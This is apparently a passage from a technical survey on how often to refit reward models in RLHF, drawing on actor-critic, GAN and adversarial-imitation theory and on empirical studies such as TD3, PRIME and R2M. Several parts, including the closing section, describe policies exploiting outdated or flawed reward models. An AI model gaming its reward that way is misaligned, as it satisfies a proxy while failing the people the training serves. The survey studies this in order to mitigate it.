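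With a fast reward model, ordinary gradients are enough. The reward model stays accurate on the answers the policy currently gives, and the policy has no incentive to influence future refits. However, this requires a steady supply of fresh labels. The developer also gives up any chance of the mutual gains that Zrnic and colleagues found, because an RLHF policy trained with ordinary gradients does not hold back in anticipation of the model's reaction, as the agents in their work did to produce those gains.

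These arguments favour making the reward model the faster learner when the data are preference labels on a language model's answers and the developer can afford the labels. When the data are fixed demonstrations, it is better to make the policy the faster learner, because the reward model's full derivative then takes little compute to calculate and its objective does not reward predictable answers.

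### Policies without a unique best response

Most guarantees for a slow reward model assume that each reward function leads to one optimal policy. This assumption seems to fail for language models, because many parameter settings produce the same answers and training can end at different policies.

The KL penalty removes part of the problem because it gives each reward function exactly one optimal distribution over answers, even if many parameter settings produce that distribution. Without such a penalty, several policies can be optimal. Zeng and colleagues prove that, as their entropy bonus fades, the optimal policy approaches the one with the highest entropy among these. The reward model's objective is therefore well defined even when the inner problem has many solutions.

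Their proof still requires finitely many states and actions, a PL-type condition and an invertible Hessian. The last assumption is a problem even for the simple policies they analyse, which store one number per action in each state and turn these numbers into probabilities. Adding the same constant to all of a state's numbers leaves the policy unchanged, so the Hessian is not invertible unless one number per state is fixed. Neural networks have many more such redundancies.

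*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, by Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), evaluates the reward model by the average result of the policies that a fixed, randomised training algorithm returns. This average exists even if every run ends at a different policy, and its definition requires neither a unique best response nor a PL condition.

The remaining difficulty is to calculate its gradient without differentiating through a whole training run. Saxena and Aggarwal replace every reward $a$ used in training, where $|a|\le A$, with a random value that equals $2A$ with probability $\tfrac12+a/(4A)$ and $-2A$ otherwise. If $A = 1$, a reward of 0.5 becomes 2 with probability 62.5% and −2 with probability 37.5%, so its average is still 0.5. The reward model now affects training only through these known probabilities, so the algorithm can estimate the gradient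 from the random values drawn and the quality of the final policy.

This adds a lot of noise. In the example, the standard deviation of the random reward is about 1.9, nearly four times the reward itself. The number of samples needed to reach an accuracy of $\epsilon$ in both the inner and the outer problem grows like $\epsilon^{-8}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Every training run also starts from the same initial policy, so each reward-model update requires training a policy from scratch.

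Saxena and Aggarwal still assume bounded rewards that vary smoothly with the reward model's parameters, and a simulator that can restart from any state it has visited. Text generation meets the second requirement because a language model can continue from any partial answer. Their inner problem includes a constraint, such as a limit on harmful behaviour, and some policy must satisfy it with a fixed margin for every setting of the reward and constraint functions. The guarantee is again for a stationary point, and how close the returned policy is to optimal depends on what its architecture can represent.

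## What actor-critic and adversarial training show about update ratios

Researchers trained coupled learners long before RLHF existed, and their work on two families of methods includes proofs and experiments on how fast each learner should update. In actor-critic methods, one learner acts and the other predicts how much reward will follow. In adversarial training, one learner produces images or actions, and the other learns to tell them apart from real examples.

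### Actor and critic

The actor is a policy, and the critic estimates the policy's value function $V(s)$, which is how much more reward than its average the policy will collect from state $s$ onwards. RLHF with PPO usually includes a critic too, called the value network, which predicts the scores that the reward model will give as reward.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, study the classic algorithm, in which both learners update after every action. Suppose the actor takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, receives reward $r_t$ and reaches state $s_{t+1}$. The algorithm then computes the temporal-difference error

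$$\delta_t = r_t - \bar r_t + V_{w_t}(s_{t+1}) - V_{w_t}(s_t)$$

where $\bar r_t$ is a running estimate of the average reward and $w_t$ stands for the critic's parameters. Both updates use this error:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_t\,\delta_t\,\nabla_w V_{w_t}(s_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \gamma_t\,\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The critic's step size is $\alpha_t$ and the actor's is $\gamma_t$. If the average reward is 1, the action's reward is 2, and the critic's value estimates are 5 for the old state and 5.5 for the new one, then $\delta_t = 1.5$. The critic raises its estimate for the old state, and the actor makes the action more likely in that state.

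### How a slow critic misleads the actor

The exact gradient of the average reward weights each $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ by the true value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The actor uses $\delta_t$ in its place. Let the critic's value be wrong by $e(s)$ in each state. Any part of the error that depends only on the current state averages out, because the action probabilities always sum to one. What remains is a bias in the policy gradient of

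$$\mathbb{E}\big[e(s')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The critic therefore misleads the actor when it misjudges the places to which different actions lead.

A critic that updates too slowly can steer the actor away from the better action. Suppose two actions earn the same immediate reward, but under the current policy the first leads to a state worth 3 and the second to a state worth 2. The first state was worth only 1.5 under an earlier policy that handled it badly. If the critic still values it at 1.5, it rates the first action 0.5 below the second instead of 1 above it, and the actor learns to avoid the first action. The actor then visits the first state less often, so the critic gets less data to correct its estimate.

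In *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis make the critic fast so that its error vanishes as training goes on. Their step sizes satisfy the usual conditions on sums and squares, plus $\sum_t(\gamma_t/\alpha_t)^d < \infty$ for some $d > 0$, which is slightly stricter than the vanishing ratio in Borkar's theorem. A ratio of $t^{-0.4}$ satisfies this condition with $d = 3$, but $1/\log t$ fails for every $d$ even though it goes to zero. Their actor also takes shorter steps when the critic's parameters are large. They prove that, with probability one, the gradient repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero if the critic learns from complete stretches of experience. If the critic relies more on its own estimates of later states, they prove only that the gradient comes within some distance of zero.

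In actor-critic training, the critic doesn't have to learn the whole value function. The policy gradient depends on the values only through their correlation with $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, so an actor with 10 parameters needs a critic that is right in at most 10 directions, however many states there are. The same formula applies when a reward model's score replaces the value. An error shared by every answer to a prompt does no harm, like the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores. An error is harmful if it favours a direction in which the policy can move. These directions change as the policy moves, so a harmless error can become harmful even if the reward model stays the same.

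*Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) proves that actor-critic training can also converge when the actor learns faster than the critic, for problems small enough to store one number per state. With a fast critic, the algorithm imitates policy iteration, which evaluates a policy fully before improving it, whereas with a fast actor it imitates value iteration, which always acts on the current value estimates and corrects them one step at a time. In experiments, the two orders did about equally well in accuracy and computing effort. The reversed order relies on a known reward. In discounted problems, each round of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, wherever the estimates start, but no comparable process moves a reward model towards human preferences while the policy trains on its scores.

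### What a slower actor costs

For actor steps proportional to $t^{-\sigma}$ and critic steps proportional to $t^{-\nu}$, with $0<\nu<\sigma<1$, Wu and colleagues bound the smallest squared policy gradient so far by a constant multiple of

$$t^{-(1-\sigma)} + t^{-\nu}\log t + t^{-2(\sigma-\nu)}$$

plus an error that remains if the critic cannot represent the true values. The first term is large when the actor's steps shrink too quickly for it to make progress. The second is noise in the critic, and the third is the critic's squared lag behind the actor.

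The three terms balance at $\sigma = 3/5$ and $\nu = 2/5$, where each falls roughly like $t^{-2/5}$. Reducing the squared gradient to $\epsilon$ then takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ samples. Raising the actor's exponent to 0.8 slows the first term to $t^{-0.2}$, and raising the critic's to 0.5 slows the lag term to $t^{-0.2}$. Either change alone raises the number of samples needed for $\epsilon = 0.01$ from the order of $10^5$ to the order of $10^{10}$. Under the balanced schedule, if both learners start with equal steps, the critic's are only ten times as long as the actor's after 100,000 updates.

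*Non-asymptotic Convergence Analysis of Two Time-scale (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) independently reached the same order, up to logarithms. Chen and Zhao (2022), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, then improved on it while keeping the ratio of the two step sizes constant. For a run of $T$ updates, their critic's step size is $1/\sqrt T$ and their actor's is $c/\sqrt T$, where $c$ is the fixed ratio. The squared gradient and the squared critic error both fall like $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, so bringing both below $\epsilon$ takes about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples.

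| Schedule | Order of samples | At $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Critic retrained from scratch before each actor update | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | 100,000,000 |
| Critic and actor update together, speeds separate | $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ | 100,000 |
| Critic and actor update together, constant ratio | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 |

The last column omits constants and logarithms. The first schedule requires many samples because the actor needs about $\epsilon^{-2}$ updates, and the critic needs about $t$ new samples before the $t$-th update. Each time, the critic discards its estimate for a nearly identical policy.

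A simplified version of Chen and Zhao's proof, with two errors instead of three, shows why a constant ratio can be enough. Let $Z$ be the average squared critic error and $G$ the average squared policy gradient. Each is bounded by a small term $u$, which vanishes as $T$ grows, plus a contribution from the other:

$$Z \le u + c\,k_1\sqrt{ZG}, \qquad G \le u + k_2\sqrt{GZ}$$

The ratio $c$ appears in the first inequality because a slower actor moves the critic's target less. If $u$ were zero, the inequalities would give $Z \le (c\,k_1k_2)^2Z$, which forces both errors to zero when $c\,k_1k_2 < 1$. If $u$ is small, both errors are of the same order as $u$. This is the small-gain argument from control theory. It resembles example B, where every refit interval is stable if the loop gain is below 1.

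*A Small Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic* (2022) uses the same idea and finds that the number of samples needed grows like $\mu^{-2}\epsilon^{-2}$, where $\mu$ is small when the critic's learning problem is badly conditioned. Halving $\mu$ thus quadruples the number of samples, whereas an earlier analysis implied a sixteenfold increase.

"Single-timescale" means that the ratio between the two learning speeds stays constant, but the speeds need not be equal. Chen and Zhao's proof requires $c$ to stay below a threshold that depends on constants nobody knows in advance, and the critic may still have to be many times faster than the actor. A growing separation is sufficient for convergence, but a large enough fixed separation can be too, as it is near the minmax points that Fiez and Ratliff studied. The figures in the table are upper bounds, so they show that a constant ratio has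 better proven guarantees, but not that it trains faster.

*A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) still cites $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ and $\epsilon^{-2}$ for the two schedules. Both results concern stationary points and assume a critic that is linear in fixed features. For problems with finitely many states, Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove the stronger result, in *On the Convergence of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, that about $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples bring the policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one. The earlier stationary-point result would imply the weaker bound of $\epsilon^{-4}$. Both learners' step sizes shrink like $k^{-2/3}$ over $k$ iterations, faster than the usual $k^{-1/2}$.

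### Delayed policy updates in TD3

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots. TD3 updates the critic at every time step and the policy at every second one, which is the best-known practical use of an update ratio.

"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" uses an experiment on a one-legged hopping robot to motivate updating the policy less often than the critic. The critic usually learns from values provided by a target network, a slowly updated copy of itself. When the policy was held fixed, the value estimates converged whether the copy followed the critic slowly or immediately. When the policy was also learning, an immediate copy made the estimates diverge. The divergence therefore came from the interaction between the policy and the critic.

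TD3 has two other new parts. It trains two critics and uses the lower estimate as the target, which counters the policy's tendency to pick actions that a critic overrates. It also adds noise to the actions in the critics' targets. The table gives the average return over ten runs of a million steps. The baseline is DDPG, an older algorithm, with TD3's networks and settings but none of the three new parts.

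| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 with an ordinary critic target | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Baseline | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Baseline with the delay | 7,589 | 1,465 | 2,460 | 896 |

Removing the delay lowered the return by 27% on Hopper and 10% on Ant, and slightly raised it on the other two tasks. The drop on Ant may be chance, because full TD3's best returns there had a standard deviation of about 1,000 across the ten runs. The drop on Hopper is probably real, since the standard deviation there was 115. Where the delay did not improve the return, it still halved the number of policy updates with little or no loss in return.

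Correcting the critic's overestimates mattered much more than delaying policy updates. Without that correction, the return on Ant fell by 80%, even with the delay in place. Delaying the updates gives the critic time to learn, but it does not remove a bias that the critic's own targets keep producing.

Fujimoto and colleagues updated the policy once every two critic updates and did not test longer delays. They expected a longer delay to reduce the critic's errors further but also to leave the policy with too few updates, because they trained the critic only once per time step. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about the best ratio. It also used networks with only two hidden layers.

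### Two learning rates for generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real. The discriminator resembles a reward model more than a critic does, because it learns what counts as good from examples.

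In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) give each network its own learning rate. Their rule is Borkar's pair of noisy updates, with step size $b_n$ for the discriminator and $a_n$ for the generator. Under the conditions of Borkar's theorem, including $a_n/b_n \to 0$, they prove that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve by making a small change on its own.

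The experiments used constant rates. Heusel and colleagues measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image-recognition network's features for generated and real images. A lower FID is better. DCGAN and WGAN-GP are GAN designs, and the other names in the first column are image collections.

| Experiment | Discriminator rate | Generator rate | FID | Single rate | FID |
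|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 12.5 | 0.0005 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 36.9 | 0.0001 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, LSUN | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 57.5 | 0.00005 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 24.8 | 0.0001 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 9.5 | 0.0001 | 20.5 |

Separate learning rates did better in every row of the table, but in the DCGAN rows the generator's rate was 5 to 50 times the discriminator's, even though the theorem treats the generator as the slower learner. The discriminator may still have converged first, since the learning rate alone doesn't determine how fast a network learns, especially under Adam, but the table doesn't show whether it did.

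In the WGAN-GP rows, the original method updated the discriminator five times for each generator update, while the new rule updated it once, at three times the generator's learning rate. Measured as steps times learning rate, the discriminator's speed relative to the generator fell from five to three. Both methods also had similar training time, in which the new rule could make more generator updates. These results are good evidence for tuning the two learning rates separately, but weaker evidence that more separation produces better images.

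### Discriminators that judge behaviour

Adversarial imitation learning applies the same idea to actions. A discriminator learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the policy's, and its output becomes the policy's reward. The loop is much like online RLHF, with demonstrations in place of preference labels.

*Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) recommends a discriminator about twice the size of the policy network, with a large learning rate that decays slowly, because the policy's behaviour keeps changing. It also recommends training the policy about three times as fast as the discriminator. These recommendations are compatible because the discriminator can take fewer but larger steps. If it takes one step for every three policy steps, but each is ten times as long, it still moves more than three times as far as the policy. The advice comes from practical experience with one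 system, not a controlled comparison of ratios.

The same work found that the discriminator needs noise, since otherwise it can always distinguish the expert from the policy, and nothing the policy does scores well. A better critic always helps the actor, but a discriminator can become too accurate to be useful. If it classifies every action as the policy's with complete certainty, its output no longer separates close imitations of the expert from poor ones. A preference-trained reward model runs less risk of this, because its labels compare two of the policy's own answers and always mark one as better.

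*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) covers discriminator training and regularisation in a much larger study, with more than 50 design choices and over 500,000 trained agents. Its results suggest that demonstrations from artificial agents are a poor proxy for human ones, so choices that work with artificial data may fail with human demonstrations. Similarly, a refit schedule that a developer has tuned only against a gold reward model may fail with human feedback.

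### Where human labels change the picture

When the policy changes, the correct values for a critic change too, even in states that the critic has already learned. The same happens to a discriminator. Its best response is

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{p_E(s,a)}{p_E(s,a)+p_\pi(s,a)}$$

where $p_E$ and $p_\pi$ are the frequencies with which the expert and the policy choose action $a$ in state $s$. If these are 60% and 20%, the discriminator should output 0.75. Once the policy matches the expert, it should output 0.5, although the action is as good as before.

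People's judgement of two given answers doesn't depend on which policy is being trained, so a reward model's old labels remain true. The model needs refitting mainly because the policy has moved to answers it scores inaccurately. If it generalises well, the policy can move a long way without a refit. Even a perfect critic, however, goes out of date when the policy changes, because it estimates the current policy's returns. The case for very frequent updates is therefore weaker for reward models than for critics, as long as someone checks the reward model's accuracy on the policy's new answers.

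The ratios don't transfer to reward models, because a critic gets a new target from every action without needing a label. The online schedule of Asghari and colleagues takes two policy steps per batch of labels, the reverse of TD3's ratio, so its 200,000 labels cover 6,250 policy steps. Two new batches per policy step, as in TD3, would require 800,000 labels for the same number of policy steps. A developer could instead take more reward-model steps on the labels already collected, but the reward model would then change faster without any new information and eventually fit the noise.

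The advantage of $\epsilon^{-2}$ over $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ in Chen and Zhao's sample counts has no direct counterpart in RLHF labels. In actor-critic methods, each sample updates both learners, so slowing the actor wastes data. In RLHF, labels cost much more than the policy's answers. Slowing the policy takes more computing time, but it need not require more labels if the developer collects them less often per policy step. For RLHF, the useful part of Chen and Zhao's result is that a fixed ratio can be enough.

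The most serious difference concerns answers that the policy rarely gives. Chen and Zhao assume that every policy explores enough for the critic to learn all its parameters, and note that the critic may otherwise fail to converge. Language models violate any comparable assumption. An answer with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear among the 51,200 answers in a round of 25,600 comparisons. Suppose the reward model overrates it by one point, and otherwise scores it like the alternatives. With $\beta = 0.1$, that one point raises its probability to roughly 2% in the policy's best response, so a single round of training can make an answer that no annotator has seen appear regularly.

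When an actor moves towards an action that the critic overrates, it receives the true reward for that action, and the critic's next update starts to correct the mistake. A reward model gets no such correction from the policy's training, so it keeps giving an overrated answer the same inflated score until someone labels that answer. Extra reward-model steps cannot replace these labels, and the developer therefore has to collect them soon after the policy begins to give new kinds of answers.

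## Choosing how often to refit the reward model

The refit interval determines how long the policy can exploit each of the reward model's mistakes. The theory of coupled learners explains why the interval matters but doesn't specify what it should be for a particular run. Experiments since 2017 have mostly compared frozen reward models with refitted ones, and few have varied the interval.

### From early failures to current practice

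Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used people's choices between short video clips to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. While the policy acted, people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared collecting labels throughout training with collecting them all at the start. When all the labels came at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and policies that maximised this part sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on endlessly. Both versions used the same number of simulated labels, so the difference came from when the labels were collected.

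Christiano and colleagues asked for labels less often as training went on, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of time steps. Under this rule, steps 1 million to 2 million get as many labels as steps 2 million to 4 million. The early labels give the policy a usable reward, and the later ones let the reward model adapt to new behaviour.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the benefit of refitting the reward model depended on the task. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers 71% of the time preferred the policy trained with refits to one whose reward model was fitted only to the original model's outputs. When the task was to continue a text in a given style, training without refits worked about as well, possibly because such tasks need very few labels.

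Anthropic retrained the reward model and policy for a conversational assistant about once a week on fresh comparisons, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on the original, static dataset. The new data contained many more high-quality answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that this helps because a reward model fitted to the initial model's mostly mediocre answers becomes unreliable at high scores. Even with refits, the crowdworkers' ratings of Anthropic's policies did not match the reward models' predictions.

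*RLHF Workflow* (2024) says the Claude and LLaMA-2 projects showed the value of repeated refits, but notes that outsiders lack full access to their data and training details. Researchers who use the iterative scheme tend to choose a few large rounds, which *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) justifies by the resources needed to update a language model. Frozen reward models are also still used. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) freezes its reward models in a navigation task to keep the policy's learning from affecting a comparison of four ways to train them.

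Verifiable rewards need no refits, because a correct answer to a sum stays correct however the policy changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) reports that by early 2025 the leading models relied mainly on such rewards. Some developers also use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. A rubric needs no refitting to comparisons, but a policy can learn to satisfy the criteria without giving better answers, and someone then has to revise the criteria.

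### Offline, periodic and online updates at Google DeepMind

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most direct comparison of refitting schedules for language models. They compared the three schedules described at the start, with 1, about 8 and 3,125 refits. The policy was Gemma 9B, which has about nine billion parameters, and each reward model was about the same size. A separate reward model, based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the labeller.

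They measured each policy by its win rate on 1,000 prompts it had not trained on. For each prompt, the simulator calculated the probability of preferring the new policy's answer to the starting policy's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

One cycle of the online schedule works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the simulator compares two of them, chosen at random, for each prompt.
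2. The reward model takes one step on the 64 new labels.
3. The policy takes a step on the same prompts. It learns from the pair that the simulator compared and from the pair that the reward model scores highest and lowest.
4. The policy takes another step on 64 further prompts, using only the reward model's scores.

The periodic and online schedules both achieved much better win rates than the offline schedule for the same number of labels. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates as curves without stating the values. They say that shorter periods improve results more, though they tested only one period, 400 batches.

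Updating the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model, did somewhat better than offline RLHF but worse than the online schedule. A reward model can score answers that nobody has labelled, so each label supports more policy training.

### How much of the gain comes from frequent updates

A fourth method, information-directed exploration, achieves the headline result that fewer than 20,000 labels can match 200,000 offline labels. It updates as often as the online schedule but also chooses which answers to compare. It adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, and each network estimates the probability that one answer beats the other. For each prompt, the algorithm picks the pair of answers on which these estimates vary most.

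The method looks for pairs on which the networks in the ensemble disagree, which an average prediction near 50% doesn't always indicate. If all 100 networks put the probability at 50%, the variance is zero, and a label would teach the ensemble little. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and a label helps determine which half is right. In one of the paper's examples, where a prompt asks for the sentiment of a comment, labeling the pair "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" would be a waste, while comparing "positive" with "Neutral" would be informative.

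The online schedule and information-directed exploration update on the same schedule, so the difference between them mainly reflects the choice of comparisons. The ensemble method also uses a slightly larger network to turn the model's internal representation into a score, but the larger network alone did not improve the other methods.

The difference between the offline and online schedules is harder to attribute, because several things change at once:

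| Feature | Offline and periodic | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for each refit | Original parameters | Current parameters |
| Policy steps for 200,000 labels | About 3,100 in the final training run | 6,250 |
| Pairs per prompt in each policy step | 2 | 4 |
| Choice of pairs for the policy | Random | Partly the highest and lowest scores |
| Small positive term in the policy's signal | No | Yes |

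The online policy therefore learns from about four times as many pairs for the same number of labels. The offline and periodic schedules share their update rules, so comparing them better isolates the effect of refitting. But this comparison can't show the effect of refitting during the first 20,000 labels, because the first periodic refit happens only after 25,600.

The study supports both updating frequently and choosing informative comparisons, but it does not quantify the benefit of frequent updates alone. A developer who refits more often but changes nothing else therefore shouldn't expect a tenfold reduction in the labels needed.

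The larger claim, a thousandfold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fit each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

and extend both curves beyond the data. A million labels is five times the largest number they tested, and the matching billion offline labels is 5,000 times that number. Their two figures, tenfold at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold at a million, imply that ten times as many well-chosen labels are worth about 150 times as many offline ones. A small error in either exponent $b$ would change the result enormously. The curve also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison, although either might level off earlier.

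### Why online runs collapsed

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms "tank", meaning their performance collapses after some number of batches. They found a remedy that gave better results than keeping a checkpoint from before the collapse or lowering the learning rate to postpone it.

Their remedy is a small constant $\epsilon$, the "affirmative nudge", in the signal that trains the policy. For an answer $y$ compared with another answer $y'$, the policy moves along

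$$\Big(p_\phi(y\succ y'\mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $p_\phi$ is the reward model's probability that $y$ wins. The algorithm applies this rule to both answers in a pair. If the reward model gives the better answer a 70% chance of winning, the signals without the nudge are +0.2 and −0.2. With an illustrative nudge of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so the policy learns more from the answer it should give than from the one it should avoid.

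The experiments show that the nudge works but do not isolate the cause of the collapse, though the update rule suggests one. A negative signal makes an answer less likely without specifying what should replace it, so some of the lost probability can go to answers that nobody has compared. The negative signal's push also does not fade as an answer's probability approaches zero, whereas a positive signal's push fades as the probability approaches one.

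The KL penalty in this algorithm does little to stop a slow drift, because it doesn't refer to the starting policy. It pulls the policy towards an anchor, a moving average of the policy's own recent parameters:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

If $\eta$ were 0.99, the anchor would trail a steadily moving policy by 99 updates' worth of movement, no matter how far the policy had gone. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it moves in total.

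The nudge would cancel out on average if the answers came from the policy's full distribution, because probabilities always sum to one. But the algorithm collects answers by choosing only among the five likeliest tokens, or pieces of text, at each position. Let $S$ be the total probability that the policy gives to those five tokens. For a token drawn from this set $T$ in proportion to its probability, the average direction is

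$$\sum_{y\in T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{S}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = \frac{\nabla_\theta S}{S} = \nabla_\theta\log S$$

So the nudge steadily raises the share of the five most likely tokens and lowers the share of the rest. This would counteract a drift towards text that the policy would normally never write. The calculation ignores the pairs that the algorithm picks by score, so it explains at most part of the effect.

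If this explanation is right, the policy's update rule caused the collapse. Refitting the reward model less often would not fix the cause, and it would give the policy more time to exploit an outdated reward model.

### Updating at every step when labels are free

Frequent refits are easiest when a program supplies the labels. Cui and colleagues use this in PRIME, a method for training language models on mathematics and code. PRIME combines an ordinary check of the final result with a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of an answer. Human labels for every step would cost far too much to update this model continuously, so PRIME trains it only on whether the final answer is correct.

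The reward model $\pi_\phi$ is itself a language model, and it scores each token by comparing its own probability with that of a fixed reference model:

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 30% and the reference model gives it 15%, the token earns $0.69\beta$. The sum of the token scores is the score of the whole answer. Training raises this sum for correct answers and lowers it for wrong ones, and the individual token scores follow without any labels of their own.

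In each iteration, the policy generates several answers to each problem, a program checks them, the reward model takes a training step on the results, and the policy takes a training step too. The reward model is therefore refit once per policy iteration. Cui and colleagues compare this method with one that uses a frozen process reward model, and conclude that online updates are key to the method's success.

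In reported experiments, PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer samples than training on final results alone and did 6.9% better on difficult mathematics problems. Those figures measure the benefit of adding step-by-step rewards, so they don't show how much updating the reward model online contributes.

An outdated process reward model may do more damage than an outdated ordinary one, because it gives the policy many scores per answer to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that adding up imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and lets a policy exploit single steps with spuriously high scores.

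Unlike human preferences, PRIME's labels are easy to collect and almost free of noise, which weakens the usual argument against very frequent refits. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out that PRIME works only for tasks with a binary outcome. Its method trains a similar reward model on comparisons between pairs of attempts, which brings it closer to RLHF.

### Updating at every step without new labels

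*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model after every policy step without collecting new labels. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while writing an answer. For each update, R2M treats the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. To limit computation, it updates only the final scoring layer and a small module that reads the hidden states.

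The table gives their results with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. The figures are win rates, corrected for answer length on the dialogue tasks.

| Reward model | Dialogue, Qwen 3B | Dialogue, Llama 8B | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on preference labels in advance, then frozen | 22.8% | 30.5% | 67.3% |
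| Scoring layer updated every step | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M did best everywhere, but the third row is more informative about refit frequency. The method in that row updates the reward model as often as R2M does, but without the policy's hidden states. It did slightly better than the frozen model on dialogue, but its win rate on summaries was more than 8 points lower. Frequent updates can therefore do harm if the reward model learns only from its own earlier scores, because each update makes it more confident in its existing mistakes.

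R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on a test set of human-style preference data, from 72.3% for the frozen model to 77.4% and 78.6% after the two dialogue runs. But not all of the policy's improvement depends on better comparisons. When Huang and colleagues removed the Bradley-Terry loss, the Llama policy still reached 31.5%, keeping about half of its gain over the frozen reward model. The remaining loss only widens the gaps between an answer's score and the scores of its competitors. These results are good evidence for giving a reward model information about the current policy, but R2M cannot replace fresh labels as a check on shared mistakes.

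A single refit can also help without new human labels. Lang, Huang and Li (*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy in the usual way, then had it write ten answers to each prompt. They grouped answers with the same meaning. If the largest group contained at least half of the answers, they treated its highest-scoring answer as preferred to a random answer from outside the group. They retrained the reward model on the original labels plus these artificial ones, and used it to train a new policy.

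The new policy's win rate against a fixed competitor rose from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated judges and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human judges. The artificial labels agreed with the simulated annotator only 59% of the time, but the original reward model was less accurate, ranking pairs of the trained policy's answers correctly only 56% of the time, little better than chance. Lang and colleagues do not report the reward model's accuracy on the starting policy's answers, so some of this low accuracy may come from pairs that were hard to tell apart.

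### When a frozen reward model is enough

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, found that freezing the reward model can work well. They used seven small tasks, four on grids and three with simulated robots, whose rewards contain a flaw that a policy can exploit. They took or adapted all but one of the grid tasks, and all the robot tasks, from earlier work. In one robot task, an arm should reach a target but earns a large bonus if it stays in a small region for 15 steps.

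The reward model was first trained on data without the exploit, then frozen while the policy continued to learn from its scores. In five of the seven tasks, the policy did as well as an "oracle" policy trained on the true reward. A reward model that kept learning would have done worse, because it would have fitted the bonus as soon as the policy found it.

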